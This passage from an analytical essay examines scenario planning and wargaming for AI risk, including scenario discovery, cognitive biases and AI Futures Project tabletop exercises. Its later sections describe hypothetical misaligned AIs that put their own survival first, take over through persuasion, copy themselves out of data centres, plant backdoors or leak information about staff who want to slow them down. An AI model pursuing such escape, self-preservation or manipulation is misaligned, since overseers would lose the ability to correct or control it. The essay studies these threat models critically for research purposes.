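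They also tested legal liability for AI developers against AI 2027. At the story's critical point, an American company doesn't know whether its most advanced system is aligned, and a Chinese competitor is two months behind. The threat of lawsuits hardly affects what happens next. A supporter of liability could reply that the law is meant to deal with misuse instead. The group accepts this, but wants the supporter to describe a future where liability matters and ask how much they had to change the story to make it matter.

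A policy that passes the test isn't necessarily good, and the group compares the test to requiring a blueprint from a construction firm before considering its bid. A reader commenting on the post fairly objects to the question about interests, since leaders sometimes act on ego or whim. The writer also decides what every side does, so the method lacks the separate decision centres that Schelling wanted. The group says its own tabletop exercise helps with this, because each participant pursues the goals of one role.

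### Scenario discovery

People often see hand-picked scenarios as arbitrary or biased, as *Scenario discovery* (2025), a university lecture, observes. If someone has a computer model of the problem, an algorithm can do the picking. Bryant (2009), in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms*, described scenario discovery as using algorithms to identify sets of plausible future conditions that may lead to unacceptable policy outcomes. It works like this:

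1. Analysts give each uncertain input a range of values.
2. They run the model hundreds or thousands of times, drawing the inputs from across those ranges.
3. They decide what counts as a bad outcome and mark every run that has one.
4. An algorithm searches for a few simple conditions that contain many of the marked runs and few of the others.

The result is called a box because each condition limits one input to a range. The analysts then describe the box in words, and that description is the scenario.

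Two measures show how good a box is. The manual for an energy-planning tool, OSeMOSYS-RDM's *PRIM Analysis*, defines coverage as the fraction of the interesting cases that the box captures, and density as the fraction of the cases in the box that are interesting. When the interesting cases are the bad ones,

coverage = bad futures in the box / all bad futures

density = bad futures in the box / all futures in the box

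Suppose a model of a rogue-AI outbreak produces 1,000 futures, of which 200 are bad. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Condition | Futures | Bad futures | Coverage | Density |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,000 | 200 | 100% | 20% |
| Detection is slow | 400 | 160 | 80% | 40% |
| Few cloud companies cooperate | 375 | 140 | 70% | 37% |
| Both | 150 | 120 | 60% | 80% |

The last box holds 150 futures, of which 120 are bad. Its coverage is 120/200, or 60%, and its density is 120/150, or 80%. The other 80 bad futures are outside it, so the analysts would set aside the 150 futures inside and search the rest for a second box.

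Tightening a box usually raises its density and lowers its coverage. The most widely used algorithm, the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), starts with all the futures and repeatedly cuts a thin slice off one end of one input's range, choosing the slice whose removal most improves the box. Kwakkel and Cunningham (2016) point out in *Improving scenario discovery by bagging random boxes* that this is a form of hill climbing, which can get stuck on a result that no small step improves, even when a better one exists elsewhere.

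A box can also be accurate but hard to use. In the EMA Workbench tutorial *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, 89 of the model's 882 cases were of interest. The first box contained 45 of those 89 and no other cases, so its density was 100% and its coverage 51%. But it restricted six inputs, and few officials would remember a scenario with six conditions.

People in a discussion would probably suggest slow detection and might raise poor cooperation, but they would be much less likely to work out that either one alone leaves most futures safe while the two together usually end badly. An algorithm can find such combinations, as well as the point at which a delay becomes dangerous. It can also show that a widely discussed factor makes little difference in the model.

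A scenario discovery algorithm searches only the inputs it receives, so if the model leaves out public panic, no box will include it. A box can still reach 100% density, because the simulated outcomes don't depend on panic, and analysts may take this as a sign that their explanation is complete. People in an exercise can supply the missing variable, and analysts can then add it to the model and see whether the boxes change.

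The density of 80% depends on how the analysts drew their inputs, often evenly across each range for lack of better information, so it isn't the probability of disaster under those conditions either. All the organisers of the AI scenario sets described above chose their scenarios by judgement. This is understandable, because a simulation needs equations for how governments, companies and AI systems behave in a crisis, and nobody has well-tested ones.

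### What a scenario does to people's judgement

Each added detail makes a story more vivid and less probable. Take the future in which the coalition of democracies leads, and suppose that each of its five assumptions has an 80% chance of holding if the ones before it hold. The chance that all five hold is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33

A reader who finds every step likely may well conclude that the story is likely too, although it is twice as likely to fail somewhere. (The United States might still come out ahead by another route, so 33% applies to this story and not to the ending.)

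Levine feared in 1964 that playing a scenario would make it seem probable, and later experiments support him. The psychologist John Carroll (1978) asked some people to imagine Gerald Ford winning the 1976 US presidential election and others to imagine Jimmy Carter winning. People rated a candidate's victory as more likely if they had imagined it. Carroll found a similar effect when students imagined a good or a bad season for the University of Pittsburgh's football team. His participants only imagined an outcome, whereas players in an exercise may spend a day making decisions within a scenario. The AI Futures Project warns that its own method carries the same risk, because people rate events as more likely when they can easily imagine them.

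Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a more general account in 1994, which they called support theory. People judge a description of an event by the support it brings to mind, s, so the judged probability of A rather than B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Breaking an event into parts brings more possibilities to mind, so people tend to give the parts a higher total probability than they give the whole event. In one experiment, students put the chance that a death was from natural causes at 58% on average. When others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the three averages added up to 73%, although they cover the same deaths.

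A set of AI scenarios divides the future in the same way. Three of the five Ottawa scenarios included a superintelligence, so participants who judged them one at a time might well have given superintelligence a higher total probability than if someone had asked them directly whether it would exist by 2030.

Experts have this problem too. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock describes exercises in which specialists considered the futures of Canada and Japan, including the possible secession of Quebec. As they worked through more detailed versions of each future, they raised their probabilities until those for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100%. The effect was stronger among the experts who drew on many ideas, who were otherwise the better forecasters. Their forecasts also tended to become less accurate, because they gave too much weight to dramatic changes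 that didn't happen.

Scenario planners reasonably reply that they want to widen people's attention, not set probabilities. The Centre for Future Generations considered giving likelihoods and decided against it, and the Government Office for Science put them outside the scope of its report. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that neither AI expertise nor forecasting methods yield reliable predictions, so strategists should evaluate their options across several plausible futures.

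Even so, decisions about what to prepare for depend on probabilities. Cass-Beggs and da Mota say governments would be irresponsible to ignore AGI or superintelligence even if the chance within five years were only 5%. This is a good argument if the chance is around 5% or higher, but the scenarios can't establish that. Organisers who want probabilities should probably ask for them before the exercise, presenting all the alternatives together and requiring the probabilities to add up to 100%.

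The evidence that scenarios widen attention is modest. Paul Schoemaker, who had worked at Shell, reported in 1993 that business students gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working with scenarios, which suggests less overconfidence. The ranges widened when the scenarios were believable, but extreme scenarios could narrow them, which is a problem for designers who choose extreme futures on purpose.

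Shardul Phadnis and colleagues (2015) tested scenarios on working professionals who were judging long-range investments in freight transport. The scenarios did not reliably change how confident the professionals were, but after using several, they tended to prefer more flexible investments.

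## Setting a live opponent against the plan

Even a carefully chosen scenario can mislead a defender if its writer has already decided what the attacker will do. Suppose a criminal group wants to use AI to break into a bank and has three routes, which succeed with probability 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 (all figures are invented). The bank spends its budget on the first route and cuts the probability there to 0.1. If the exercise scripts the attackers to take the first route anyway, the risk appears to fall from 0.5 to 0.1. But attackers who can choose will switch to the second route, so the risk really falls only to 0.4, and the scripted exercise overstates the benefit of the defence by a factor of four.

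Attackers who know the odds choose the route most likely to succeed, so the risk equals the largest of the three probabilities. Once the first probability is below 0.4, spending more to lower it doesn't reduce the risk. This can change which defence is worth buying. Suppose that for the same money the bank could train its staff to spot intrusions, which would reduce the chance of success on every route by a third.

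| | No defence | Block route 1 | Train staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Route 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.33 |
| Route 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.27 |
| Route 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.13 |
| Risk from a scripted attacker | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.33 |
| Risk from an attacker who switches | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.33 |

Blocking the first route looks better in the scripted exercise, but training is better against attackers who switch routes. Real attackers may not notice the new defence, or may lack the skills for another route. If they switch with probability q, the risk after blocking is 0.1 + 0.3q, and training is the better choice only if q is above about 78%. The bank therefore needs to know how readily its attackers adapt, which a scripted exercise doesn't measure.

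A successful defence can also make an overlooked route matter. Suppose a fourth route works 45% of the time and isn't on anyone's list. While the first route works half the time, the attackers have no reason to use the fourth. Once the bank blocks the first, the fourth becomes their best option and the risk is 45%.

### Scripts and free play

In a one-sided exercise, the organisers write the adversary's moves beforehand and only the defenders make choices. In two-sided free play, a live opponent chooses its own moves and can react to the defence. According to a Slate article on military wargames, many are scripted for both sides and fewer are free play.

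With a script, every group faces the same attack, so organisers can compare their responses. Organisers can also rehearse a rare attack that a live opponent might never choose, or write in a change of tactics, such as an inject reporting that the attackers have moved to the second route. Such an inject tests how defenders cope with a switch someone foresaw, but it can't show whether an attacker would switch, how soon, or to what.

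If a live opponent gets round a defence, and the umpire is right that the method would work, then at least one person with those resources could think of a way to do it. An opponent's failure shows much less, just as a factor's absence from a few runs shows little. Free play is also harder to repeat, since the next opponent may try something else.

Several AI crisis exercises script the adversary. RAND ran its societal warfare exercise seven times between June 2025 and April 2026 with every player on the American side, and the script had China escalate from an influence campaign to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Scripting the adversary affects some findings more than others. Players struggled to identify who was behind the campaign in time to respond, and they found gaps in coordination between federal and state officials. A script can reveal problems like these because they don't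 depend on what China does next.

The players also concluded that conventional diplomatic, economic and cyber responses might be insufficient. That depends on how China would react, and no team played China. A threat of sanctions might have stopped the campaign or provoked a worse one. The same limitation applies to Robot Insurgency and to every exercise in which RAND uses its scripted two-turn format. The Washington exercise and Adler's are less limited because they had players for China and for the AI.

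### The Western Approaches Tactical Unit

The best-known case of a game improving a defence comes from the Battle of the Atlantic. In January 1942, the Royal Navy set up the Western Approaches Tactical Unit in Liverpool to study how U-boats attacked convoys and to train escort crews. Its head, Gilbert Roberts, had become keen on wargaming while teaching at the navy's tactical school in the 1930s, and the navy had discharged him on medical grounds in 1938. Slides by Admiralty Trilogy, a publisher of naval wargames, describe him as essentially an amateur in anti-submarine warfare. He based the unit's game on the navy's rules from the 1920s.

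*The Strength of the Wolf is the Pack* (Lloyd, MacKay and Price, 2025) describes the tactics the escorts faced. The U-boats in a German "wolf pack" formed a line across a convoy's likely path, and the first to see it called in the others. Once they arrived, each commander attacked alone. The most successful commanders, known as aces, slipped through the ring of escorts at night on the surface, where British underwater detection was of little use. From inside the convoy, they fired short-range electric torpedoes that left no trail of bubbles.

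The unit used the floor as a giant board to play out such attacks. Parkin (2020), in *The Wargame That Revealed a Nazi U-Boat Tactic*, credits the game with solving the mystery of how the U-boats did it. Lloyd and colleagues describe how the unit thought through each attack from both sides. After firing, some U-boat aces let the convoy pass and came out at the rear. The unit responded with a manoeuvre codenamed "Raspberry", in which the escorts converged on the U-boat. Crews could then practise on the floor, which was valuable because they rarely had time to train together at sea.

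The unit's contribution to the Allied victory is hard to determine. In May 1943 the Allies sank 42 U-boats, and Germany temporarily withdrew the rest. Lloyd and colleagues rate the unit's tactics as highly effective, but they attribute the victory to years of improvement in tactics, escort numbers, weapons, sensors, training and air cover.

Royal Navy researchers also worked out how the Germans could do better. One of the Allies' main protections was to sail in large convoys. A convoy with four times as many ships, covering four times the area, has a perimeter only twice as long. If it also has four times as many escorts, each stretch of the perimeter has twice as many, and an ace finds it twice as hard to get in. But the U-boats could have stayed outside, lined up on the convoy's flanks under one commander, and fired long-range torpedoes into the convoy, which the British called "browning".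 The ring of escorts gives much less protection against this attack, and a large, dense convoy is an easier target. Defending one route can therefore raise an attacker's chance of success on another, so the bank example is too optimistic.

Lloyd and colleagues tested the idea with a computer simulation calibrated to two convoy battles from the winter of 1942–43. They found that browning would have greatly increased sinkings and might have given the U-boats a temporary victory. The Germans never adopted the tactic. They had no equivalent of the British research groups, their admiral Karl Dönitz kept tight personal control, and Nazi propaganda celebrated the lone ace.

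British officers playing the Germans could well have chosen browning, and the exercise would then have exaggerated the danger from the real Germans. In the bank example, 0.4 is the risk from an attacker who finds the best remaining route and is willing to take it. Real organisations often stick to a method because their leaders owe their careers to it. The navy was still sensible to prepare for browning, since it could hardly have known that the Germans wouldn't change.

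### Millennium Challenge 2002

Sixty years later, the US military gave a live opponent a large part in an experiment, then took away most of his freedom to act. The experiment, Millennium Challenge 2002, ran from 24 July to 15 August, with 13,500 service members and 42 linked simulation programs. The National Security Archive (2024), a research group in Washington, puts its cost at $250 million. U.S. Joint Forces Command, which ran the experiment, wrote in its final report that the purpose was to assess a concept called rapid decisive operations. The scenario was set in 2007 and had an American task force (Blue) confront a military commander in a Gulf country (Red), who held disputed islands. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, played the Red commander.

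In *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, Van Riper (2002) explains why he attacked first. Blue had moved a fleet into the Gulf, issued demands that expired on 27 July, and ignored his two attempts to open talks. On 26 July, he rehearsed the air attack with about two-thirds of the planned aircraft, and Blue didn't react. He expected Blue to intercept his communications, so couriers carried the most sensitive messages, and airfield towers signalled to pilots with flashing lights. The National Security Archive says the attackers used unconventional means, including launches from commercial ships, and defeated the battle group in ten minutes.

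A retired officer with 30 years' experience of surface warfare assessed that Blue had lost several major warships and four amphibious ships. The control group ruled that Blue had lost only four ships, none of them major warships or amphibious ships. Van Riper says the control group arrived at this figure by working out the minimum number of ships Blue needed to continue.

A fault in the simulation favoured Van Riper by preventing some of Blue's missiles from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. When the officer removed every hit by an air-launched missile, Blue's losses fell by one ship. The starting position probably helped Red more. The controllers had let Blue's forces deploy without interference, so the fleet was already in the Gulf when play began. Van Riper objected that he could not attack it on the way, but its presence there also put a large target within his reach.

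After the controllers had restored the fleet, they restricted Red more and more:

- At night, Blue could start a fight but Red could not.
- From 29 July, the exercise director gave orders to Red's forces without going through Van Riper.
- The controllers had Red switch on air-defence radars so that Blue could find and destroy them.
- The director forbade chemical weapons, although Van Riper's brief for the role included them.
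- When Blue could not gather enough force to take four islands, the controllers scripted a surrender on two of them.
- When Blue could not find the Red commander, the controllers scripted his location every day until his planned death on 9 August.

Van Riper concluded that from 29 July Blue no longer faced a "thinking and adaptive" enemy, and he found it hard to see how any scripted event could help assess the concepts.

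The organisers had a serious defence. Nextgov (2002) reported that General Peter Pace, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said organisers can adjust an experiment to see what results, while an exercise is closer to free play. Pace also argued that if Blue died on the first day, it would do nothing for the next 13, whereas reviving it gave the organisers 13 more days of experiment.

General Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, gave more practical reasons in a press briefing, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He said the opposing force was freethinking but "not unconstrained". Congress had required live forces as well as simulation, and the services could spare some equipment only briefly because of operations after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Organisers can reset a simulated ship quickly, but they can't keep paratroopers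 waiting while the enemy's air defences hold out. An article in War on the Rocks, based on interviews with most of the senior officials involved, argues that most accounts rely on Van Riper's view, and attributes the problems to Congress's demands, misunderstandings about the objectives and unclear lines of authority.

Pace was right that reviving the fleet was a better use of the time than stopping, but that doesn't make the later results evidence about a thinking enemy. The organisers could have reported two runs, one in which a free opponent did heavy damage and one in which Blue faced a constrained opponent. The second run was good enough for testing things that don't require a clever enemy, such as the system Kernan praised for letting the Blue commander plan with more than 400 people while in the air. Kernan was cautious about the concepts and sent only two of the four main ones forward.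 His command's final report was bolder, calling the experiment its most extensive and realistic assessment to date.

The free part of the exercise also revealed a more ordinary failure. The control group's intelligence cell assumed that once Blue had destroyed Red's main communications, Red would turn to mobile and satellite phones, which Blue could intercept. Blue's own database recorded Van Riper's different methods, but the cell gave up its assumption only after detailed briefings from Red.

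### Can role-players predict real opponents?

Van Riper found a weakness in Blue's plan, but nobody can say whether a real Gulf commander would have attacked the same way. Researchers can test whether players act like the people they represent by using conflicts whose outcomes are already known. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher in New Zealand, did so with material from earlier experiments by J. Scott Armstrong of the Wharton School.

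*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) used six real conflicts, with most of the names disguised. Each role-player read a description of their role, then one of the conflict. Groups with one person in each role then acted out the conflict until they reached a decision or ran out of time, usually within an hour, and picked the option closest to their decision from a short list. Game theorists and other people who did not role-play read the same descriptions and chose the outcome they thought most likely.

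The 158 role-plays involved 933 people. For comparison, 290 people made 207 unaided forecasts, and 21 game theorists made 99 forecasts. The role-plays matched the real decision 64% of the time, against 37% for the game theorists and 28% for unaided judgement. Picking at random would have been right 27% of the time.

One of the six conflicts, about a drug company and its customers, had no opponent for the players to deal with, because the customers were absent. Without it, the game theorists' accuracy fell to 28%, about the same as chance, while the role-plays stayed at 61%. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, left it out and added three new conflicts of types that game theorists had tried to predict. These are the combined results, as the percentage of forecasts that were correct:

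| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Artists' protest over state support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football pay dispute | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Selling appliances in supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telephone company takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steel company investment | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| One employee's pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
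| Iraq and Syria over the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay dispute | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Role-play was the most accurate method in all eight conflicts. If it were no better than asking game theorists, the chance of beating them every time would be (1/2)⁸, or about 0.4%. The most common role-play outcome matched the real outcome in seven of the eight conflicts, which is a good reason to run an exercise several times. Before the results were known, people with an interest in conflicts expected game theorists to do best, with a median guess of 50%.

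Reading about the roles doesn't seem to improve forecasts. Green cites an earlier experiment by Armstrong and a colleague in which people who received role descriptions but did not act them out forecast no better than people who received none. This fits Schelling's view that separate teams produce something a single analyst cannot, but it doesn't show whether the benefit comes from facing an opponent or just from acting in a role.

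Green's results call for caution because he tested only eight conflicts, which he chose partly because information was available. For six of them, someone compiled the list of possible decisions after the conflict had ended. Choosing from about four options is also much easier than predicting an open-ended crisis, although every method had the same list. The game theorists were self-selected, since only 21 of the 558 Green wrote to took part, and he found no evidence that they built formal models.

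Most of the players were students, which could make the results either more or less impressive. For the nurses' dispute, Green also ran two groups of experienced negotiators, managers and mediators. Neither group reached an agreement in an hour and a half, but when he asked what would have happened, both chose the real outcome. Two groups are too few to show whether experience helps.

Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, argued that the first study's design had favoured game theory, so the real advantage of role-play was probably larger. He was not a neutral critic, though, because he had supplied much of the data. Green partially replicated the study in 2005 with three more conflicts, in which role-play was right 63% of the time, game theorists 39% and unaided judgement 33%. But Green ran both studies, and he could find no comparisons of this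 kind by anyone but himself and Armstrong. An independent team still needs to repeat the work, preferably on conflicts that haven't ended yet.

A correct prediction is useless if nobody believes it. In 1999, managers at the New Zealand electricity company Contact Energy role-played how competitors would behave in a new market. The result differed so much from what they expected that they ignored it. One of them later told Green that the role-play had "already foretold the future" and that ignoring it had been costly for the company.

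### Misuse and state rivalry

The case for a live opponent is strongest in a rivalry between governments over AI. A few people on each side make the decisions, they respond to each other, and they often have only a few options, such as accepting an inspection, refusing it or retaliating. The conflicts Green studied had much the same structure. However, only the Euphrates dispute was between governments, and game theorists were already right about it 75% of the time. Green's players also had the relevant facts in a few pages, whereas an American playing a Chinese official has to guess at instructions and internal disputes that Beijing keeps secret.

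For AI misuse, the military cases are a better guide than Green's experiments. A criminal choosing a target in secret doesn't negotiate with the defender, so evidence on predicting negotiated decisions is of little use in predicting what he will do. But he can look for the weakest point, as Van Riper did, and a person playing him can show the defenders a route they overlooked. Role-play can't establish how likely that route is to work. If a player proposes to copy a model's weights and remove its safeguards, the organisers need a test or an engineer's estimate of the probability of success.

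An organiser can measure the effect of adaptation by running the same exercise with a scripted attacker for some groups and a live one for others. The live attacker has read the defence plan and can change tactics every turn. If the defence holds in most of the scripted runs but few of the live ones, its apparent strength depends on the attacker not adapting. The live attacker should write down each change of tactics and the reason for it, so that specialists can judge afterwards whether a real attacker would have the knowledge, money and patience to do the same.

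In all these cases, the live opponents were people playing other people. An organiser who wants to test a plan against a hostile AI has to find someone to play an opponent that may be more capable than the player.

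## Playing an AI that is more capable than the players

A retired general can play an enemy commander because the two have similar training and think at about the same speed. In many AI scenarios, however, the most important actor should be able to out-plan everyone in the room, including the person playing it. The organisers can grant this actor abilities, such as writing software a hundred times faster than people, but they can't give the player better ideas.

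### The AI Futures Project's exercise

The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the forecast AI 2027, runs an exercise in which the AI is one of the roles. According to its *About Us* page, the group has run the exercise more than 30 times, and it takes four hours and 8 to 14 people. Play begins in April 2027 in the forecast's storyline. An American company has just built a superhuman coder, and China has stolen its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so it can run its own copy. The group starts there because it considers this the last point at which its forecast is anywhere close to robust. After that, it expects governments to consider extreme moves.

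Participants have played the US president, the leading AI labs, China, Europe and the AI safety community. Adler, who published his account in his newsletter *Clear-Eyed AI* in June 2025, began by rolling dice to set his AI's values. The organisers use dice because they believe nobody yet knows how to make an AI behave as its developers want. He rolled an AI that wasn't evil but would put its own survival ahead of doing right by humanity. Each round covered a few months, and the AI became more capable every round, including at training even more powerful systems.

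Dice rolls determined the goals of the AI Adler played, and the AI 2027 forecast set how fast its abilities grew, but he had to come up with its plan himself. The AI Futures Project says that more than a dozen earlier runs of the exercise informed AI 2027, so a new run that unfolds like the forecast adds little support for it.

A facilitator guides the play and rules on the AI's moves. A commenter on *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* who had played in one of the group's runs wished he could trust the game to respond accurately to creative strategies, but it seemed limited by how much time the game master had to improvise rulings. This is especially a problem for the AI's moves because they have the fewest precedents.

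Most runs end with someone building superintelligence. All of them include cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few escalate to a world war. The AI doesn't always win. In the Win-Win Podcast's *Wargames, Superintelligence & Quitting OpenAI* (2025), the project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, discusses why so many of his games end with one person taking over the world.

Dice alone can decide how a game ends. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly blog about AI, played the role of OpenAI's chief executive in a game at a conference in November 2024. He reports in *AI 92 Behind the Curve* that the game ended well only because the dice gave the AI something close to true morality. He thinks a misaligned AI is far more likely in such a scenario and would have made the game end badly.

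### A cautious America and a cautious China

The AI safety researcher Thomas Kwa took part in two runs that differed mainly in which government was cautious. In one, the US government was much more worried about AI, and much more competent, than the players expected it to be in reality. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible. The pause succeeded, and the humans won easily. Kwa compares the scenario to the AI Futures Project's "Plan A", in which a verified deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence until 2040 (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*).

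The AIs easily won the other run, called "Optimal China", in which China was the worried and competent government. China regarded both the risk of extinction and American dominance in AI as unacceptable. Everyone else behaved roughly as the players expected them to in real life, and the AI player drew goals from a distribution that included aligned goals, misaligned goals and combinations of the two.

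Kwa attributes the difference to bargaining power. If talks fail, the United States can carry on and probably win the race, at some risk of an AI takeover, so China will accept almost any deal that gives it a share of the future. When China made a counterproposal in the US-led run, even economic partners such as Brazil were afraid to support it. In the other run, China had nothing to offer an American government and a leading lab that didn't care about takeover. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively, though it had little time because the scenario began only about nine months before superintelligence.

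This looks like one of Bartels's alternative conditions games, but each condition had only one run, and the China player's timidity or the AI's goals could also explain the result. Kwa's argument about bargaining power is better evidence than the two endings, because anyone can check it against the real distribution of computing power and alliances.

Kwa concluded from the China-led run that AIs could effectively take over the world through persuasion early in the game, while they were very good at it but not yet superhuman. Once AIs are capable enough, everyone with strategic influence needs AI advisers, and the AIs can exploit any conflict between the people they advise. Even a model that follows its developer's written rules and accepts correction could be dangerous if it has bad values, because it could persuade the people who write the rules to change them to match those values. Kwa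 wasn't sure that real AIs would be as persuasive as those in the exercises.

In this run, the AI sought power within some ethical limits, but in their safety tests the American labs mainly checked for flagrant misconduct that it wouldn't have committed anyway. Kwa believes that good tests for power-seeking and persuasion don't really exist, because realistic test environments are hard to build. Staff at the labs could confirm or refute this, since it is a claim about current tests.

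When a power struggle broke out at an American lab, it also became important who physically controlled the computers and wrote the system prompt (the standing instructions from whoever operates the model). The AI partly wanted to follow its rules, and the players used OpenAI's real published rules as a reference. Those put principles such as human rights first and the system prompt second.

At one point, missile strikes destroyed many of the world's data centres, which made Taiwan's chip factories even more important. If, for illustration, the world's stock of AI chips equalled 20 months of Taiwanese production, one month's output would add 5% to it. If strikes destroyed three-quarters of the stock, the same output would add 20%. Kwa notes that the factories could also become more important without a war, for example if a far more efficient type of AI needed a new kind of chip. This conclusion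 doesn't depend on how clever or persuasive the AI is, so it is probably the most secure of those he lists.

### How many AIs are playing

A reader of Kwa's account objected that the exercise had too few AIs. He thought a model's goals would come largely from its prompt and the software around it, so copies with the same weights could have different goals. He expected thousands or millions of equally intelligent AIs with separate goals, and thought that using one to four was a major simplification.

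The reply was that the game did allow for many factions, but computing power was distributed very unevenly. The AIs in OpenAI's data centres essentially shared one system prompt. They made up about 20% of all AIs at the start and slightly over half at one point. The five largest factions controlled roughly 90% of the computing power, money and access to powerful people. The rest could cause trouble or warn people, but had little power. Kwa added that the general public had access to the most capable models during part of the game, and that this could have changed the outcome if a pause had happened.

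Kokotajlo had made a similar argument to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast. If one to five companies each run one to three of their smartest AIs in a million copies, he said, about ten minds will decide almost everything. (His figures allow anything from one to 15.)

Having one person play every copy of an AI is reasonable if copies with the same prompt act together, but it means the exercise can't test whether they do. Even a million copies played by one person never misunderstand or betray each other, so the AI gets perfect coordination without anyone having to roll dice for it. Organisers could check how much this matters by having two people play copies of the same model, with different prompts and no chance to talk in private.

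### What a win or a loss proves

If the AI player wins, the abilities the umpire granted were enough for a human planner to beat those opponents under those rulings. A better planner with the same goals and abilities could follow the same plan, so it should do at least as well. The win doesn't show that any AI will have those abilities, that the rulings were right, or that real governments would respond as the players did.

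A more capable AI may not do everything at least as well as the human playing it. One AI 2027 author has suggested that an AI could be excellent at AI research and still be poor at corporate politics. A player who wins by setting one executive against another may therefore have used a skill that the real system lacks.

If the AI player loses, the plan that one person found in half an hour failed, but a more capable planner might have found one that worked. For example, in a discussion of AI 2027, a critic asked why the story's misaligned AI did so little once its developer had caught it. He suggested that it could have planted a backdoor in the company's network, let a competitor steal it, or leaked damaging information about the staff who wanted to slow down. The author found these strategies plausible, though perhaps risky, but said none of them had happened in the group's wargames, possibly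 because the players lacked imagination.

A defender can therefore use the exercise to find flaws in a plan, but not to prove that the plan works. The reason the AI player loses still matters. If it loses because its own plan needs chips that take a year to make, a more capable AI would have the same problem unless it could do without them. The humans in Kwa's US-led run won by pausing, so they never had to outwit a superintelligence. Their win supports a pause only to the extent that a real one would hold. The players in Mowshowitz's game also agreed on a pause, but he thought it was too loose to work.

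A numerical example makes it easiest to see how much a result depends on the abilities granted to the AI. Suppose the AI needs three of the five members of a government committee to approve its wider use. The members decide independently, and the umpire has to decide how likely the AI is to persuade each of them.

| Chance of persuading one member | Chance of a majority |
| --- | --- |
| 20% | 6% |
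| 40% | 32% |
| 60% | 68% |
| 80% | 94% |

Nobody knows which row is right for a superhuman persuader. An umpire who chooses 60% instead of 40% more than doubles the AI's chance, even if the players say the same things in both cases, though the effect is smaller if the members influence one another. Mowshowitz found that the timing of superhuman persuasion had a big impact on how things played out.

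An umpire can also grant an ability so broad that the player has nothing left to do. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes an exercise in Washington, based on AI 2027, in which the AI openly went rogue and the players had every server in the world unplugged. The unplugging took a few months, and by then a very intelligent AI was hiding on a few computers. At the end, the players largely agreed that it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone, through hacking, social engineering or something they would never think of, and they counted the game as a loss.

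They may have been right, but the exercise didn't show it, since nobody had to produce the plan that defeated them. The players based their final judgement on what they already believed about superintelligence. The game did show that a worldwide shutdown takes time and removes the other AIs that might have helped fight the rogue one, both of which are useful points for anyone writing a shutdown plan. TIME describes a similar ending in its account of Intelligence Rising, in which an escaped AI kills everyone with new nanotechnology. The magazine says the assumption that advanced AI is likely to be dangerous is "baked into the game's rules".

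The AI's wins are most informative when they require little cleverness. Mowshowitz concluded that the companies and governments in his game would all hand decisions over to their AIs, because anyone who held back expected to lose to someone who didn't. The AIs needed no manipulation beyond appearing helpful and aligned. This outcome depends on how people behave in a race and hardly at all on how clever the AI is. It also fits the view in War on the Rocks that wargames produce "human data", whose value lies largely in how and why the players decide. Most of the evidence comes from how the other players respond to the situation the AI player creates.

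A human playing the AI can also notice problems that the AI would face. In one AI Futures run, all the AIs were misaligned, and they refused to build more powerful successors because they doubted that they could control them. In another, the American AI stopped improving AI until the lab put people it trusted in charge. An analyst could easily overlook the idea that a misaligned AI has an alignment problem of its own, but a player can think of it without superhuman planning ability. It is uncertain whether a real AI would act on this idea. Sceptics point out that it would face the same competitive pressure as the companies, because a competitor's AI might build a more powerful successor anyway.

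### Strengthening the AI's seat

One remedy is to have several people play the AI. *The Treacherous Turn is finished* presents a role-playing game in which the players together act as one misaligned AI and the game master plays the humans. The Endgame, which its designer, D. Scott Phoenix, tested in Berkeley with about 40 players, had a three-person AI team. According to *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, some players were unsure whether that team was a superintelligence or a group of people misusing AI models, which would make the game's results hard to interpret. A reader of the same post proposed letting an online crowd play the AI, and a reader of Mowshowitz's account thought AIs should play the role.

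If each person has a 10% chance of thinking of a particular winning plan, there is a 41% chance that at least one of five people working separately will think of it. Organisers can also give the AI team the scenario a week early or let it read the human teams' notes. These measures make a loss for the AI somewhat more informative, but they don't help with plans that no human would think of.

Technical advisers can improve the rulings. If the AI tries to copy itself out of a data centre, an engineer can work out that one terabyte takes a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit connection. The umpire can then consider whether anyone would notice in that time, instead of just deciding whether the AI escapes. Advisers can help much less with abilities that nobody has measured, such as superhuman persuasion. For those, the umpire would do better to resolve the same move twice, assuming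 a low level of the ability and then a high one, and record whether the ending changes.

The design of the AI's abilities needs the same scrutiny. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* suggests that the AI players begin almost as spectators and gain powers as companies release better models, until they become "virtually unstoppable". This matches its author's fears about superintelligence, but the rules then predetermine any finding that the AI wins late in the game. The interesting question is whether the humans act before the AI reaches that level.

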